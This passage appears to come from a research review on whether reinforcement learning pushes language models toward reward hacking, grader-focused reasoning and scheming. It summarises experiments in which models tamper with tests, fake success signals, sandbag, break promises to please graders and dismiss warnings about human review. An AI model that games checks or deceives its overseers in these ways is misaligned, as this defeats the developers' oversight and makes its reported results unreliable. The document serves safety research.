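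Drift can also undo scheming. Once a model performs well in training regardless of its ultimate goal, the content of that goal no longer affects its reward. Carlsmith notes that the goal might then drift, which would make scheming a poor way to protect it.

Training might favor motives that are simple to represent or need little reasoning, even if they earn no more reward than others. Many goals can motivate scheming, so training could select one that is especially simple. But a schemer has to work out that reward serves its long-term goal and watch for chances to defect, which takes extra reasoning. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage in simplicity, although he isn't sure that either is large. Mallen adds that the reasoning behind "seek reward only because it serves my goal" never has to change what the model does in training, so it may disappear and leave a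 model that simply seeks reward.

Geodesic suggests another pressure in the same direction. If a schemer sometimes defects during training, its motive produces the rewarded behavior slightly less reliably than a sincere motive would, so reinforcement should gradually favor the sincere motive.

The lower row of the table is easier to reach if the long-term goal arises for reasons unrelated to training gaming. Carlsmith points out that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that doesn't yet know about other episodes may learn to want gold coins in general, because in training this works as well as wanting them only in the current episode. Developers may also try to give models long-term goals because they want help with long projects. When such a model comes to understand its situation, it may see that performing well in training serves its goal. It can reach that conclusion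 by reasoning within a single episode, without a series of rewarded steps.

The ladder would still matter in this case, because the model would learn from it how to work out what graders want. A goal learned in one place could combine with a skill learned in another, much as EQU combined parts that had earned rewards in simpler functions. The experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows that reinforcement can preserve such a combination even when it rewards only one part. They trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions either as "Alice", who was right on questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, or as "Bob", who did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same apart from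 the label. The researchers had built both characters into the model, so the experiment shows that reinforcement can select between existing policies, but not how a harmful one would arise.

One way to keep a model from developing long-term goals is to offer it choices between reward now and more of what it wants later, and penalize it for waiting. Developers would have to do this before the model understands that it is in training. But they would have to think of the right choices, and a pretrained model may already know so much about AI training that it soon recognizes its own situation.

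Developers may keep one model and discard another even if both earn the same reward. Mallen describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward inside an isolated system. A model that cares only about current reward should accept, even if it expects to be retrained afterward, while a schemer should decline because it needs to remain in use. If developers discard or retrain every model that accepts, they add a selection pressure toward scheming that the reward does not provide.

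This pressure could also work in smaller steps. A reward-seeker might first become what Mallen calls an influence-seeker, which wants to keep its influence over the AI's behavior and will sacrifice current reward to do so. Once developers deploy it, its short-term aims are largely satisfied, so a slight concern for longer-term influence may guide more of its decisions. Mallen also suspects that long-term motives tend to prevail when a model reflects on its motives, because a desire for reward in this episode gives the model little reason to preserve that desire for the future.

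This is the most complete account of how a reward-seeker could become a schemer, but it is an argument about incentives, without experiments on each transition. Mallen acknowledges that the same selection could also leave the model a reward-seeker. If developers retrain it after every honest test, it may learn not to believe that the tests are honest.

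## How reward hacking gets started and whether it spreads

Reward hacking is a useful test case for training gaming because it is much easier to measure and, like training gaming, must first occur by chance before training can reinforce it. The most capable models evidently do learn to hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models increasingly cheat on tests. Experiments with open models show in more detail how hacking begins and whether a model that has learned to hack on one task then hacks on others.

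### Exploits that models rarely tried

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with flawed grading programs, covering 26 types of exploit. One grader accepts any code with a particular string in a comment. A harder exploit requires code that changes the test inputs before the grader uses them to compute the right answers. A separate, secure grader checks whether the code works. Each problem description contains clues to the flaw, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

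The group trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. It tried single attempts, second attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed grader's rewards and the secure grader's grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

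EleutherAI then trained models to imitate 371 examples of hacks, covering 13 exploit types, and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in less than 5%. Qwen was about as able to find exploits as GPT-OSS but tried them less often. Reinforcement learning depends on what a model tries, so this could explain the slow learning in the earlier runs, although those runs used smaller Qwen models.

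### How a rare hack takes hold

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measures how much the starting frequency matters. The company, which provides tools for training models, had a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write stories about an ancient forest. The model received extra reward whenever a story contained a certain word, which the prompt didn't mention.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half the stories contained it |
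|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

After 100 steps, "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories and was still becoming more common. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks develop slowly but that no level of rarity makes them safe. The experiment can't support a claim that general. The percentages for the three rarest words match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so even "Tuesday" was common enough to appear about once every five training steps of 128 stories each. A hack that occurs once in a billion attempts would almost certainly never appear in such a run. The company itself lists a starting probability above zero as one of the conditions for hacking.

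The intended task also affects how quickly a hack spreads, because the two compete. In another set of runs, the model had to follow explicit writing rules, such as using exactly five sentences, and received hidden reward for using the word "silver". With seven rules and partial credit for each, "silver" took 77 steps to reach half the responses. It took 38 steps when the model got credit only for following every rule, which it almost never did, and 47 steps with a single easy rule that it already followed. The hack therefore spread faster when the model could gain little more reward from the intended task, either because the task was too hard or because the model had already mastered it.

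A model can start reward hacking without having the idea of cheating. In EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators*, researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to imitate some types of exploit and tracked how often it used others. It did so in two of about 10,000 attempts near the start of training, and in 61% of attempts at the last checkpoint they tested. They also searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in the reasoning before 62.5% of 56 hacks from an early checkpoint, compared with 16.7% of 192 hacks from a later one.

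The early hacks look accidental. The model reasoned about the problem normally and wrote code that the flawed grader happened to accept. If reinforcement learning works similarly, reward could strengthen hacking before the model thinks about graders, and deliberate hacking could develop from there. But these models learned by imitating hacks, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement would produce the same sequence.

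### A few hacks among the demonstrations

Demonstrations can unintentionally make hacking common enough for training to reinforce. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game. The model has to combine a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, to make a target, such as 57. It writes its answer in one file but can also edit a second file that contains the test, so it can pass the test without solving the problem. Training rewards passing the test, while the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

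Eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained directly with reinforcement learning. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack the reward, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then added an imitation stage before reinforcement learning. They collected solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Filtering training data this way is common. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, though nobody had asked it to, and about 1.2% of the remaining solutions, or roughly 190, were hacks.

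After imitating these solutions, the models still hacked in almost none of their attempts. Reinforcement learning changed this within 100 steps. Of the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had resisted hacking before, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. In a final test, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the time. Among the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B hacked less than 20% of the time. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data and trained Qwen2.5-7B again, its hacking rate stayed near zero, so that model's hacking depended on those few examples.

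Group-relative training makes the size of the effect less surprising. A model that copied the 1.2% rate exactly would produce at least one hack in about one of every eleven groups of eight attempts. If o4-mini's habit carried over, these hacks would be concentrated on problems the model couldn't solve, where a group's only success gets the strongest reinforcement.

The researchers built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, so that they could separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of the amount of data. They tested three models with 3 billion parameters each. A higher share of hacks generally led to earlier hacking. Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time with any of the three sets. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached roughly 45% to 52%.

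The share of hacks in the training data seems to matter more than their number. The large data set contained about 190 hacks, and Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on it. The small set with 5% hacks contained 100, yet the same model then hacked about 80% of the time. Honest examples may also reduce hacking somewhat. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, more than after any of the three mixtures.

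Demonstrations may also determine which hack a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini, almost always rewrote the test so that it would accept anything. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack without demonstrations, never touched the test but changed the problem. In one attempt it failed to reach the target of 57, found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 equals 175, and changed the target to 175. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that demonstrations teach a specific way to cheat. This is plausible, since o4-mini's hacks included changes to the test, but some of the contrast may come from differences between the two Qwen models.

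Contamination at this level is realistic. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 recorded solutions from the training data of an open coding agent. Language models reviewed the solutions that demonstrably behaved differently from the correct fix, and classified 6.9% of all 873 as wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. In another public data set the figure was 5.4%. Many of these may be honest mistakes, which wouldn't necessarily teach a model to cheat.

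### Learning about hacks from documents

A model can also learn that a hack exists without seeing anyone use it. Synthetic document finetuning, the method that Højmark and colleagues used to change what o3 believed about its grader, does this in four steps:

1. Researchers write down the facts they want a model to believe, such as that a certain trick makes the tests pass in a certain environment.
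2. Another language model writes tens of thousands of documents that treat these facts as true, in the form of news articles, research papers and blog posts.
3. The researchers train the model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. They often mix in ordinary text. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), for example, uses about 56,000 documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.
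4. They question the model to check whether it now treats the facts as true.

Anthropic used this method in a 2025 experiment with coding environments it uses to train its commercial models. Researchers told a model about possible hacks, through either synthetic documents or the prompt, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behavior to broadly harmful behavior emergent misalignment.

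Outsiders had no access to Anthropic's models or environments, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, repeated the experiment with open models and public programming problems (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They left three loopholes in the environment, one of which lets a program exit with the code that signals success before any test has run. Their roughly 70,000 documents described all three loopholes. They trained two sizes each of Olmo 3, a fully open family of models, and GPT-OSS.

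| How the models learned about the hacks | Olmo 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Hints in the prompt only | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |
| Documents and hints | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

The prompts with hints described the hacks in detail and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use the hacks anyway under most of the training settings. Golechha and colleagues combined documents and hints because of a configuration mistake.

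The documents gave the models knowledge of the hacks but hardly any tendency to use them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models mentioned the three specific hacks in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% before training on the documents. On coding tasks without hints, they hacked only very rarely before reinforcement learning, while the original models never did. This small tendency was enough for reinforcement learning to build on in Olmo but not in GPT-OSS, although GPT-OSS 20B had hacked more readily in EleutherAI's finetuning tests. Neither family is simply more prone to hacking, and the comparison is uneven because the Olmo models came straight from pretraining and a further stage of text training, whereas the GPT-OSS models had already gone through all of OpenAI's later training, which may have made them less likely to try a hack.

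Ordinary pretraining text also covers reward hacking and could have a similar effect, but the dose in this experiment was much larger. In the document stage, the models trained only on synthetic documents about hacking, and went through them twice. The result shows that training on documents about a behavior can make it likely enough for reinforcement to strengthen it, but not how many documents this takes when they are a tiny part of a large collection.

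### From one kind of hack to another

Hacking could be a step toward a more general interest in reward only if it spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Khalifa and colleagues took models trained on the arithmetic game and tested them on two collections of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The models could see only some of the tests, and another language model judged whether each solution that passed those tests was a cheat.

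| Model | HumanEval, original model | HumanEval, after training on the game | LeetCodeDataset, after training on the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% | 14% |

A third model, Qwen3-8B, cheated on HumanEval at a rate of about 3% after imitating the demonstrations and 17% after reinforcement learning, so at least in that case reinforcement caused most of the spread. In the game, the models had learned to tamper with the files, but on HumanEval they mostly wrote code that returned the expected outputs for the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a disposition to exploit rewards. But the models may have learned something narrower, which was to prioritize passing the test whenever they saw that kind of prompt. The HumanEval prompt used almost the same layout as the game and repeated the statement that only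 passing the test would earn reward.

Hacking can also spread between tasks that look less alike. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to get high scores from a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of human judges. They used three domains: cheating on code, sycophancy (such as abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees) and needlessly long answers. Training on code alone raised the rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy alone raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

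These effects are large in both directions, but the setup encouraged hacking more than ordinary training would. The model also earned reward for fooling a detector that looked for exploitation, so it practiced concealment along with hacking. The baseline for the reported rates is the same model before reinforcement learning. A model trained for equally long on sound rewards would be a better baseline, because some of the rise in sycophancy might come from reinforcement learning in general.

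*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML 2026, finds a more limited spread. Models trained in four "vulnerability games", each with a different loophole. Depending on the game, a model could earn reward by behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test, overstating its confidence, copying text that an automatic metric favors, or changing its own score in an exposed data field. Models often learned these exploits, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. The exploits carried over to other games in some combinations but not in general. They also passed from one model to another that imitated it. In several cases, an exploit was harder to remove if a model had learned it through reinforcement than through imitation.

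Reward hacking is similarly uneven in finished models. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play text games in which a simulated file system contained shortcuts, such as a file with the answer to a word puzzle. In runs of ten puzzles with continuous memory, models often needed several games to find the file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. A model's use of one shortcut poorly predicted its use of another. GLM-5.1 read an opponent's secret instructions in 60% of runs but tampered with the opponent's input in only 5.7%. GPT-5.4 exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of runs but never opened the hidden solution. If training had given these models a single strong drive to exploit whatever is available, their rates should have been more even, although the shortcuts also differ in how easy they are to find and use.

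### Hacking without wider misalignment

The evidence that reward hacking spreads to other kinds of harm is weaker than the evidence that it spreads to other hacks. Golechha and colleagues found consistent hacking in their Olmo models but inconsistent misalignment. After training with documents, the models' average rate of misaligned answers across a set of tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. Rates on the other listed tests ranged from 1.5% to 15%.

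Not all of this misalignment came from hacking. When the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed, Olmo 7B still became slightly more misaligned, so the additional effect of hacking is uncertain for that model. Training on the documents also made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its model. When GPT-OSS 120B received both documents and hints, it learned to hack but became less misaligned.

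Another 2026 experiment used more varied training and produced hacking with essentially no wider misalignment. Researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on varied coding environments with many different flaws. They gave the models no documents or hints about the hacks, but used a curriculum to help them explore. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

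The trained models also hacked more often in environments they had never seen, and sometimes invented new exploits there. But they scored close to zero on nearly all the tests of sabotage, deception and cooperation with malicious users that Anthropic had used. The one exception was a test of whether a model disrupts a monitoring system, which Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Even training the model to disobey a prompt that called hacking unacceptable didn't produce misalignment.

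The spread of hacking had limits too. In a maze task, the models could have found and exploited the file that computed their reward. They usually didn't look for it, but they exploited it the few times they did. The researchers conclude that the models had learned many ways to satisfy a faulty test and had some inclination to use them, but had no general drive to seek reward. In unfamiliar settings, the models pursued reward only when it was easy to see how.

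It isn't clear why these results differ from Anthropic's. Both models can become misaligned when they imitate harmful examples, so they aren't immune. Synthetic documents may lead a model to associate hacking with a malicious character in a way that discovering hacks by trial and error doesn't. However, Anthropic also found misalignment when it used only prompts. Variety might protect against a broader change if a model that needs many different tricks learns them separately. The researchers also say their training may have been too short or too weak.

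*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later used some of these environments to train versions of GPT-OSS 20B. These models also learned to hack, even though they had first been trained in good character.

### The order and number of tasks

Most of these experiments don't test whether the order of tasks matters. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) varied the order directly, in a set of 325 training runs with small Qwen3 models. In the main setup, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution to a coding problem, but it isn't shown the function. If it writes its own version that accepts anything, it earns the same reward as for a correct solution. *SimHack* recorded the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

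Hacks took over earlier under an easy-to-hard curriculum than under many other orders of the same problems, with the same starting model. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems come late in training, when correct solutions are rare and hacks have little competition. This fits Prime Intellect's finding that hacks spread fast when the intended task is too hard for the model. Deng and colleagues also designed orders to delay hacking and used a simulator to select four of them. These postponed hacking by an average of 96.6%, nearly doubling the time before hacks took over.

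More attempts per problem also made hacking emerge earlier, since they help a model find its first hack just as they help it find its first correct solution. A model that hacked more often at the beginning sometimes took longer to reach the halfway point, so the starting rate alone did not determine the timing.

Deng and colleagues ordered problems by difficulty and by how often the untrained model hacked them. They did not arrange hacks from mild to serious, so their results don't show whether one kind of hack prepares a model for a worse one. They also used only one type of environment at a time.

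Beigi and colleagues varied the number of domains, but not their order, and found that training on all three produced more hacking than training on any one. Khalifa and colleagues trained in a single environment. Golechha and colleagues compared models and sources of knowledge about hacks, but didn't test the effect of adding environments. EleutherAI tried different mixes of exploits but got too little hacking to learn much from them. The experiment with GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 had the most varied training and also used a curriculum, but it had no comparison runs with fewer environments or a different order, so we don't know how much the variety contributed to its results.

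## Whether broad training makes models attend to their graders

Reward hacking shows up only where a grader has a flaw, but a model can think about its grader on any task, including tasks it solves honestly. Researchers have therefore also looked for that thinking directly. Most of the evidence comes from one training run of OpenAI's o3, in which they could compare checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training.

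### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for metagaming in a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. A language model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt. For example, a model asked to fix a bug for a colleague may reason about which hidden tests will later run on its code.

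Metagaming is broader than recognizing an alignment test, a scenario designed to find out whether a model will lie, cheat or sabotage. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use, and its guesses about what earns reward can be wrong.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran the checkpoints on a set of alignment tests and on OpenAI's internal collections of hard engineering tasks. A second language model read each chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and judged whether it contained metagaming. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment environments. That share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so o3 had not begun to write this everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both.

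In a test called Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily over training while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. This suggests that later checkpoints don't mention graders more often just because they write more. The reasoning also responded to incentives. In another test, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. The model reasoned more about being evaluated in this version as training went on, but the researchers found no such increase when they changed the prompt so that a low score would block deployment.

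Training seems to have changed how often the model thinks about being tested without changing how well it can recognize a test. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya asked checkpoints to tell test transcripts from real ones, later checkpoints did not do significantly better. The measured rates may also be too low, because the model came to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was judging it. The researchers noticed this only after reading many transcripts by hand.

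Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments throughout this period, so most of the reward that reinforced metagaming probably didn't come from flawed graders. Metagaming may instead have helped on tasks with sound graders, for example by leading the model to anticipate hidden tests. This is the second step of the ladder from ordinary tasks to training gaming. Or metagaming may not have helped at all, because training reinforces everything the model writes in a successful attempt, including thoughts that made no difference to the result. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that metagaming is useful in many settings, but their measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

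### What safety training changed

The version of o3 that OpenAI released had also gone through safety training, whose effect on metagaming differed greatly between tests. The table compares the last checkpoint before safety training with the released model. A dash means that Schoen and Nitishinskaya give no figure.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after |
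|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In Log Falsification, the model may have learned to be honest for the intended reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which. They point out that a metagaming model can continue to metagame after safety training. If it misjudges what a safety exercise rewards, correcting that guess may be a smaller change than learning to act on different motives.

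The models' reasoning about the reward process also increased again when OpenAI gave them more capability training after safety training, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not examine this in depth.

Expressed metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

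### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

A model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, or write about graders at length and then do something unrelated. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and measured whether its behavior changed. To change the beliefs, they used synthetic document finetuning, the method of training on invented articles that other researchers used to teach models about hacks.

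Changing one belief isn't enough to show whether a model is seeking reward. If a model comes to believe from the documents that its grader rewards a certain coding style, and then adopts that style, it may be seeking the reward, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. This kind of inference happened in early trials, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favored a style, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

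Højmark and colleagues solved this problem by setting the grader against someone else:

1. They picked pairs of Python styles that don't affect whether code works. One pair consists of two ways to build a list, with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a loop.
2. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each belief, such as "the grader prefers comprehensions". The documents describe preferences and never show a model acting on them, so there is no behavior to imitate.
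3. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on the reverse.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and counted how often each copy used comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

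Both rates measure how often a copy uses comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap means the model followed the users' preference over the grader's. A gap of zero can mean that the model ignored both preferences, gave them equal weight or didn't recall them while coding.

Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. To compare changes across tasks, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. In the example, the difference is 2.20 − (−0.85), or about 3.04.

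### Testing the method on models with known motives

To check that the gap reflects a model's motives, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For instance, when choosing between comprehensions and loops, the grader-pleasing version favored the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this version had learned its role poorly, partly because the original GPT-OSS already favored the grader.

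They then applied the method to two reward hackers trained by Redwood Research, neither of which they had used to develop it. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favor on the same style choice, across tests that set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

| Model | Original | After training that rewarded hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 points | 86 points |
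| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The difference between the models agrees with Redwood's impression that GPT-OSS had become more strongly reward-seeking. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that hacking had made the models more responsive to graders in general.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment on hackers built from the same two base models, in which researchers found no general drive to seek reward. But they also found that the models pursued reward in unfamiliar settings when it was easy to see how. A model trained on Højmark and colleagues' documents is given exactly what the grader wants and can use that information without effort. It could therefore have a large grader gap and still never try to find out what its grader wants.

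### The grader gap in o3

Højmark and colleagues measured four checkpoints of o3 from the same capability training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. They used three pairs of coding styles and compared every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, in both directions, which required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against each of the other three. When neither side was the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to anyone's preferences.

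The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test called Broken Promises, but results were mixed on a set of ordinary programming exercises that the model works through in several steps. On those exercises, the estimated probability that the gap had grown at all was between 60% and 81%, depending on the opponent.

Later checkpoints also recalled the documents more often while coding, and what they recalled was almost always about the grader. This could enlarge the gap even if the model were no more inclined to seek reward than before. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. This check is weak, because on ten of the 14 sets of tasks it kept no more than about 1% of the earliest checkpoint's samples. They also found similar increases when they compared reasoning of similar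 length and when they measured the gap in percentage points instead of log-odds.

For honesty, the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse. In Broken Promises, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish the task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger difference than the early one in Log Falsification, where the model has to decide whether to falsify official reports.

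The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had seen any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewards task completion barely changed its behavior, while believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already assumed its grader rewarded finishing the task. Its honesty when it believes the grader rewards honesty would then be fragile, because it would depend on what the model expects its grader to check.

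### When the prompt states the grader's preference

Højmark and colleagues also tried writing the grader's preference into the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. Both checkpoints again sided with the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more than the early one. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap over users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap over OpenAI's leadership went from 50 to 48. When the preferences were in the higher-priority instructions that developers write, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

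Højmark and colleagues trust the documents more than the prompts, because a prompt that announces a conflict between a grader and a user looks like a test, and a model that detects a test may choose whatever it predicts the testers want to see. In one transcript, the late checkpoint reasoned that the grader preferred double quotes but that the prompt might be a test of its loyalty to OpenAI, and it used single quotes. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was even more sensitive to such cues. It favored the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but after the researchers added one line hinting at a hidden purpose, it favored the other side by 9 and 5 points.

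Their explanation is plausible, and the late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink any gap that depends on a prompt. But before running either test, they expected reward-seeking to increase, and they prefer the method whose results match that expectation. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a small gap on a new model could just mean that the documents failed.

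### A number that earns reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test from the research on o3. The model has to output a number. The user's instructions rule out odd numbers, but a field in the prompt indicates that an odd number earns reward. The gaming rate is the share of answers in which the model follows this hint. Because the test has so little scenario, the model has no story to judge as real or fake, and the researchers can change one detail at a time.

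The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3, under many different wordings. Several variants help to explain why:

- **Other names for the field.** The model increasingly followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it had a name such as "cost" or "loss". It was therefore responding to what the field meant, and not just to an odd-looking line in the prompt.
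- **An encoded hint.** The researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to read. The late checkpoint decoded it in its reasoning and then followed it.
- **Explicit warnings.** Even when the prompt stated that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted, the late checkpoint sometimes did it anyway.
- **Human review.** The late checkpoint still followed the hint at times when the prompt warned that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff, because nobody could review so much data.

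The results do not show how the model would behave if it were certain that the warnings were true. In its reasoning, it alternates between many interpretations of the prompt, and a sentence about review is only one more clue. Højmark and colleagues included a very similar test among five further tests in which they did not use documents to change the model's beliefs. The late checkpoint did not consistently rank above the early one across those five tests.

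In the comments on the post, one reader argued that o3 probably wanted reward for its own sake, because a schemer would avoid such an obvious violation, which could lead developers to retrain it. A researcher who had worked on the test disagreed, arguing that capability training had given o3 no reason to hide misbehavior and that a schemer might correctly expect developers not to order expensive retraining over a toy exercise. The researcher added that a schemer could also have learned to pursue reward out of habit, without thinking of its long-term goal each time. The researcher doubted that o3 was capable enough to pursue a hidden long-term goal coherently, but concluded that nobody could tell which kind of reward-seeker it was.

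The contrastive method can't settle this either, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that covers both motives. Their evidence concerns only the fifth step of the ladder, a general interest in reward, and not the last step to scheming.

### How variety could matter

The o3 studies followed a single run. As training went on, the model had more practice, became more capable and saw more tasks, all at the same time, so its growing interest in graders could come from any of these. The case that variety in particular matters is still mostly theoretical. Its clearest version is *Physics of RL*, the toy model of a race between attempts that reason about reward and attempts that don't. Expected reward in one environment is

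J = p·S + (1 − p)·L.

Here p is the share of attempts that reason about reward, S is the average reward of those attempts, and L is the average reward of the others. Reasoning about reward spreads as long as S is greater than L. If p depends on a parameter through the S-shaped curve from the first section, the slope of J is p(1 − p)(S − L), which is tiny while p is small. Meanwhile, training mostly improves the attempts that don't reason about reward, because nearly all attempts are of that kind, so L keeps rising. If L reaches S before p has grown, reasoning about reward stays rare.

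Adding more environments favors the habit of reasoning about reward if that habit transfers between them and other skills don't. Each environment then raises p in all of them, while L still has to rise separately in each one. A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. While p is small, the time the habit takes to become common is roughly proportional to 1/p. Suppose that in a single environment, a habit that starts in 1% of attempts becomes common just before L catches up.

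| Starting frequency | Environments needed with full transfer | Environments needed if a fifth transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 46 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 496 |

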